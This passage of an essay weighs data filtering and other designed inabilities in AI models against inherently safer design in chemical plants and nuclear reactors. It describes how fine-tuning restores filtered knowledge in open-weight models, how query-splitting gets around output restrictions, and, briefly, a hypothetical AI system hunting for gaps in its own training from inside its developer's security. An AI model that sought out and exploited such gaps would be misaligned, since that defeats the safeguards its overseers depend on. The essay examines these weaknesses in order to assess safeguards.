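| Faults get corrected | The developer can replace or withdraw the model | Old copies stay in use unless their holders update them |

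Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can modify it, whereas a reactor's license does not let just anyone alter its pipes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues recommend requiring extra precautions at lower capability levels for such models, since the safeguards a company could apply after release are largely unavailable.

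The appeal to equal conditions therefore works for a well-guarded closed model but not for an open one. Even for the closed model, the comparison is incomplete. An engineer who knew the heights, heat and friction in Kletz's copied plant could have calculated the effect of two extra feet, but a developer about to connect a new document library has to run a test to find out how much ability it restores.

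### What you don't have can't leak

A defender might also model data filtering on the chemical industry instead of passive cooling. In June 1974, an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. On 14 December 1977, Kletz, who worked for the British chemical company ICI, gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", according to an article in the engineering magazine CEP (2023). He advised asking whether a plant needed its dangerous material at all before adding equipment to contain it. If it did, he wanted designers to use so little that it would hardly matter if all of it escaped.

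The 1984 leak at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 2,000 people, shows why designing out a hazard appeals to anyone worried about deliberate harm. NEI Magazine, a trade publication, points out that the plant made the toxic gas, methyl isocyanate, only as a step towards another product. The plant could have used the gas as fast as it made it, with a few kilograms in a pipe instead of about 100 tonnes in a tank. Sabotage may have triggered the leak. A saboteur, however clever, would have found little in the pipe to release.

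Data filtering applies the same idea to knowledge. It doesn't depend on a law of learning, because a model cannot reveal an arbitrary fact that its training text carried no information about. Kletz's classification of fire protection fits AI safeguards fairly well. A water spray is active, because something has to turn it on. Insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a worker can remove it for maintenance and forget to put it back. The inherently safer choice is a material that doesn't burn. A refusal resembles the spray. Circuit breaking resembles the insulation, because harmless fine-tuning soon undid it. Filtering resembles the material that doesn't burn, because models trained on filtered data still lacked the filtered knowledge after harmless fine-tuning.

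Whether filtering counts as inherently safer depends on the definition. Dennis Hendershot, a process-safety engineer writing in CEP (2012), requires that the reduction in hazard be so basic to the design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. Because fine-tuning a model to undo filtering does change the process, filtering arguably passes this test, though not the IAEA's stricter one. Chemical engineers can use the looser definition partly because they call a design "safer" rather than "safe", and only with respect to a particular hazard. Kletz himself wrote that such designs do not ensure complete safety.

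The objection is that knowledge doesn't behave like a stock of chemicals. To refill an empty tank with 100 tonnes of gas, someone has to make the gas or truck it in, which costs money and attracts attention. Text costs almost nothing to copy, and the person who supplies it still has it afterwards. At about four bytes per token, the 305 million tokens used to attack the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* come to

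$$305 \times 10^6 \times 4 \approx 1.2 \text{ gigabytes}$$

which takes about a minute and a half to download on an ordinary 100-megabit connection. The refilled model can be copied as well. One person's tampering, as Tse and colleagues note, can put a compromised version in the hands of many users.

Kletz's "so little that it hardly matters" also has no obvious equivalent for text, because the quantity of text left is a poor guide to the danger. Removing 98 percent of the gas from a tank leaves roughly 2 percent of the potential harm. But a filter that removes 98 percent of the relevant documents may leave every important step or none of them, since ten thousand papers can repeat the same fact and a single page can supply a missing one.

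A further problem is that filtering reduces the dangerous facts a general model knows but leaves its ability to read and learn, as the open-book tests in *Deep Ignorance* showed. Hendershot uses petrol as an example of a hazard that designers cannot eliminate, because its flammability makes it useful. They can only store less of it. A model's ability to read and learn is similar, because the model needs it to use a paper on vaccines and can also apply it to a paper on weapons.

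A defender can fairly answer that Kletz's rule never promised more than this. It couldn't stop a factory owner from building a new tank, and sometimes it only moves the hazard elsewhere. In CEP's example, a waterworks that replaces chlorine with bleach becomes safer, but the bleach factory may need more chlorine. The rule protects a site as long as its owner keeps the stock low. For a closed model, the developer is that owner, so the rule works well. But everyone who downloads an open-weight model becomes an owner, and any of them can give it the missing ability for a small sum.

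### A model that cannot write a sentence

Some inabilities come from a model's form rather than the contents of its training data. For example, a model that predicts protein shapes receives a chain of amino acids, written in a 20-letter alphabet, and returns the positions of its atoms. No input can make it write a persuasive speech, because it can only output atomic positions. A reviewer can establish this from the design without running any tests, which isn't possible for a language model trained on filtered data.

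Fine-tuning poses little threat to the protein model's restriction. An attacker could replace the model's final layer with one that produces words and train it on English, but they would have to supply nearly everything, starting with grammar, and downloading an existing language model would be easier. The attacker therefore gains almost nothing from having the protein model, which is about the most any restriction can achieve. A filtered language model already has the grammar, the general science and the ability to follow instructions, so the attacker needs to add only the missing facts.

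But a narrow model's structure rules out only the hazards outside its field. A protein model can't write propaganda, but it could still help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers have to rely on filtering again to prevent that. Maiwald and colleagues and Wei and colleagues restored much of what filters had kept out of biological models for at most about $120 of computing.

The reply also extends poorly to general models, because text can represent almost anything. A protein sequence is a string of letters, and so is a computer program. A developer could restrict the outputs, for example by letting a general model answer only "yes" or "no", so that each answer carries at most one bit. But five yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of 32 symbols, so a user could extract a page of 3,000 characters with

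$$3{,}000 \times 5 = 15{,}000$$

questions, which a short script can ask. If the weights are public, the user can simply read off the model's full output instead. The protein model can't give a speech because it has no speech to give, whereas the restricted model does have the ability and only lacks a convenient way to express it. The restriction is a control.

Other structural limits on general models are real but not very strong. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only so much computation before it produces a token, but it can do more by writing out its reasoning. A model with no connection to a laboratory can't mix chemicals, but its user can. Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop being the main focus of safety cases if capabilities keep growing, because systems will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. Narrow models can escape this trend, but they give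 up most of what makes a general model valuable.

### Gravity does not look for weak points

The strongest objection is that the events that threaten a reactor's cooling happen by chance, while a person who fine-tunes a model chooses what to try. Engineers can give a blocked pipe, a hot day or a sticking valve a probability because each happens regardless of whether it would defeat the cooling system. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible ways to fine-tune a filtered model, and only one restores the missing knowledge cheaply. Someone who picked a method at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. Someone who can test each method for a few dollars will certainly find it, and after they publish it, everyone else can use it on the first try.

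Early reactor designers did think about people as a threat. *The safety of Nuclear Reactors*, by McCullough, Mills and Teller, contains the warning that "Any system can be defeated by a great enough fool." McCullough chaired the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and Teller was a member. The NRC's copy of the paper is numbered P/853, which a library catalogue assigns to McCullough and colleagues among the papers of the 1955 UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. *Effect Of "Runaway" Reactors*, a newspaper report from Geneva that August, describes a paper read there on Teller's behalf. In 1956, Teller led the workshop that produced the TRIGA reactor.

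McCullough and colleagues thought physics could make a reactor very hard to upset. If its reactivity falls rapidly as it heats up, they wrote, only "a Maxwell demon" could make it misbehave. Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that defeats the laws of heat by sorting individual molecules. A "mere gremlin" could upset an ordinary reactor, whose power level depends on its control system. But they still wanted good supervision and gas-tight buildings, because a reactor that runs for many years will sometimes suffer several serious mistakes at once. They also hoped for a kind of fuse inside the reactor that would shut it down within about a second, and that nobody could adjust wrongly or tamper with on purpose.

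A fool's mistakes are unrelated to a design's weaknesses, so only a very foolish or unlucky person will defeat a good design, whereas a tamperer can defeat it by finding one weakness. Filtering resists fools well, but a filtered model has nothing like the fuse to protect it against a tamperer who has the weights.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that reactors face saboteurs too, yet regulators still give credit for passive cooling. Regulators deal with sabotage under separate security rules, which require barriers, guards and entry checks, so analysts can study accidents separately. AI developers could divide the work in the same way, with a safety case that credits the filter for ordinary use and a security plan that protects the weights and the fine-tuning service from attackers. This reply is sound for a closed model. It doesn't hold for an open-weight model, because attackers can work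 privately on their own copies for as long as they like, without anyone detecting failed attempts. Saboteurs have no spare reactor to practise on, but attackers can use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Guards may not be enough even for a closed model if the system itself is the source of the danger. A system pursuing a harmful goal would have reason to look for whatever its training had left out, and it would do so from inside the developer's security, using any tools the developer had given it. How likely this is remains disputed. The security rules for reactors offer little guidance on it, because a reactor core does not try to get around its safeguards.

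The objection may defeat the analogy only for misuse, since the analogy does fairly well for accidents. Tse and colleagues list two accident risks that open release makes worse. Harmless fine-tuning can erode a model's safeguards, and a flaw in one popular model can spread to everything built on it. Filtering has a good record against the first, since ordinary text doesn't contain the missing knowledge. In an accident, nobody is choosing the worst case, so it makes sense to speak of probabilities again, even for open-weight models. But filtering can also cause accidents. For example, the filtered model that mistook bone cysts for bacteria could mislead a patient. Chemical engineers would expect this because, as Hendershot writes, any change that reduces one hazard will affect others.

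Casual misuse falls between accidents and determined attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many people lack the skill or motivation to strip a model's safeguards, and a filtered model would give these people little help with misuse. With open weights, this protection lasts until a more skilled person publishes a retrained copy, which may take longer for larger models. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and fine-tuning those models takes a lot of computing and expertise.

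Defending the analogy only for accidents leaves out deliberate misuse, which is the main reason developers filter weapons knowledge. Filtering works best on specialist facts, which are dangerous mostly when someone wants to do harm. Many accidents would come instead from a model's behavior, such as acting carelessly or misreading an instruction. So the analogy is most convincing for accidents, which are the smaller part of what designed inability is meant to prevent.
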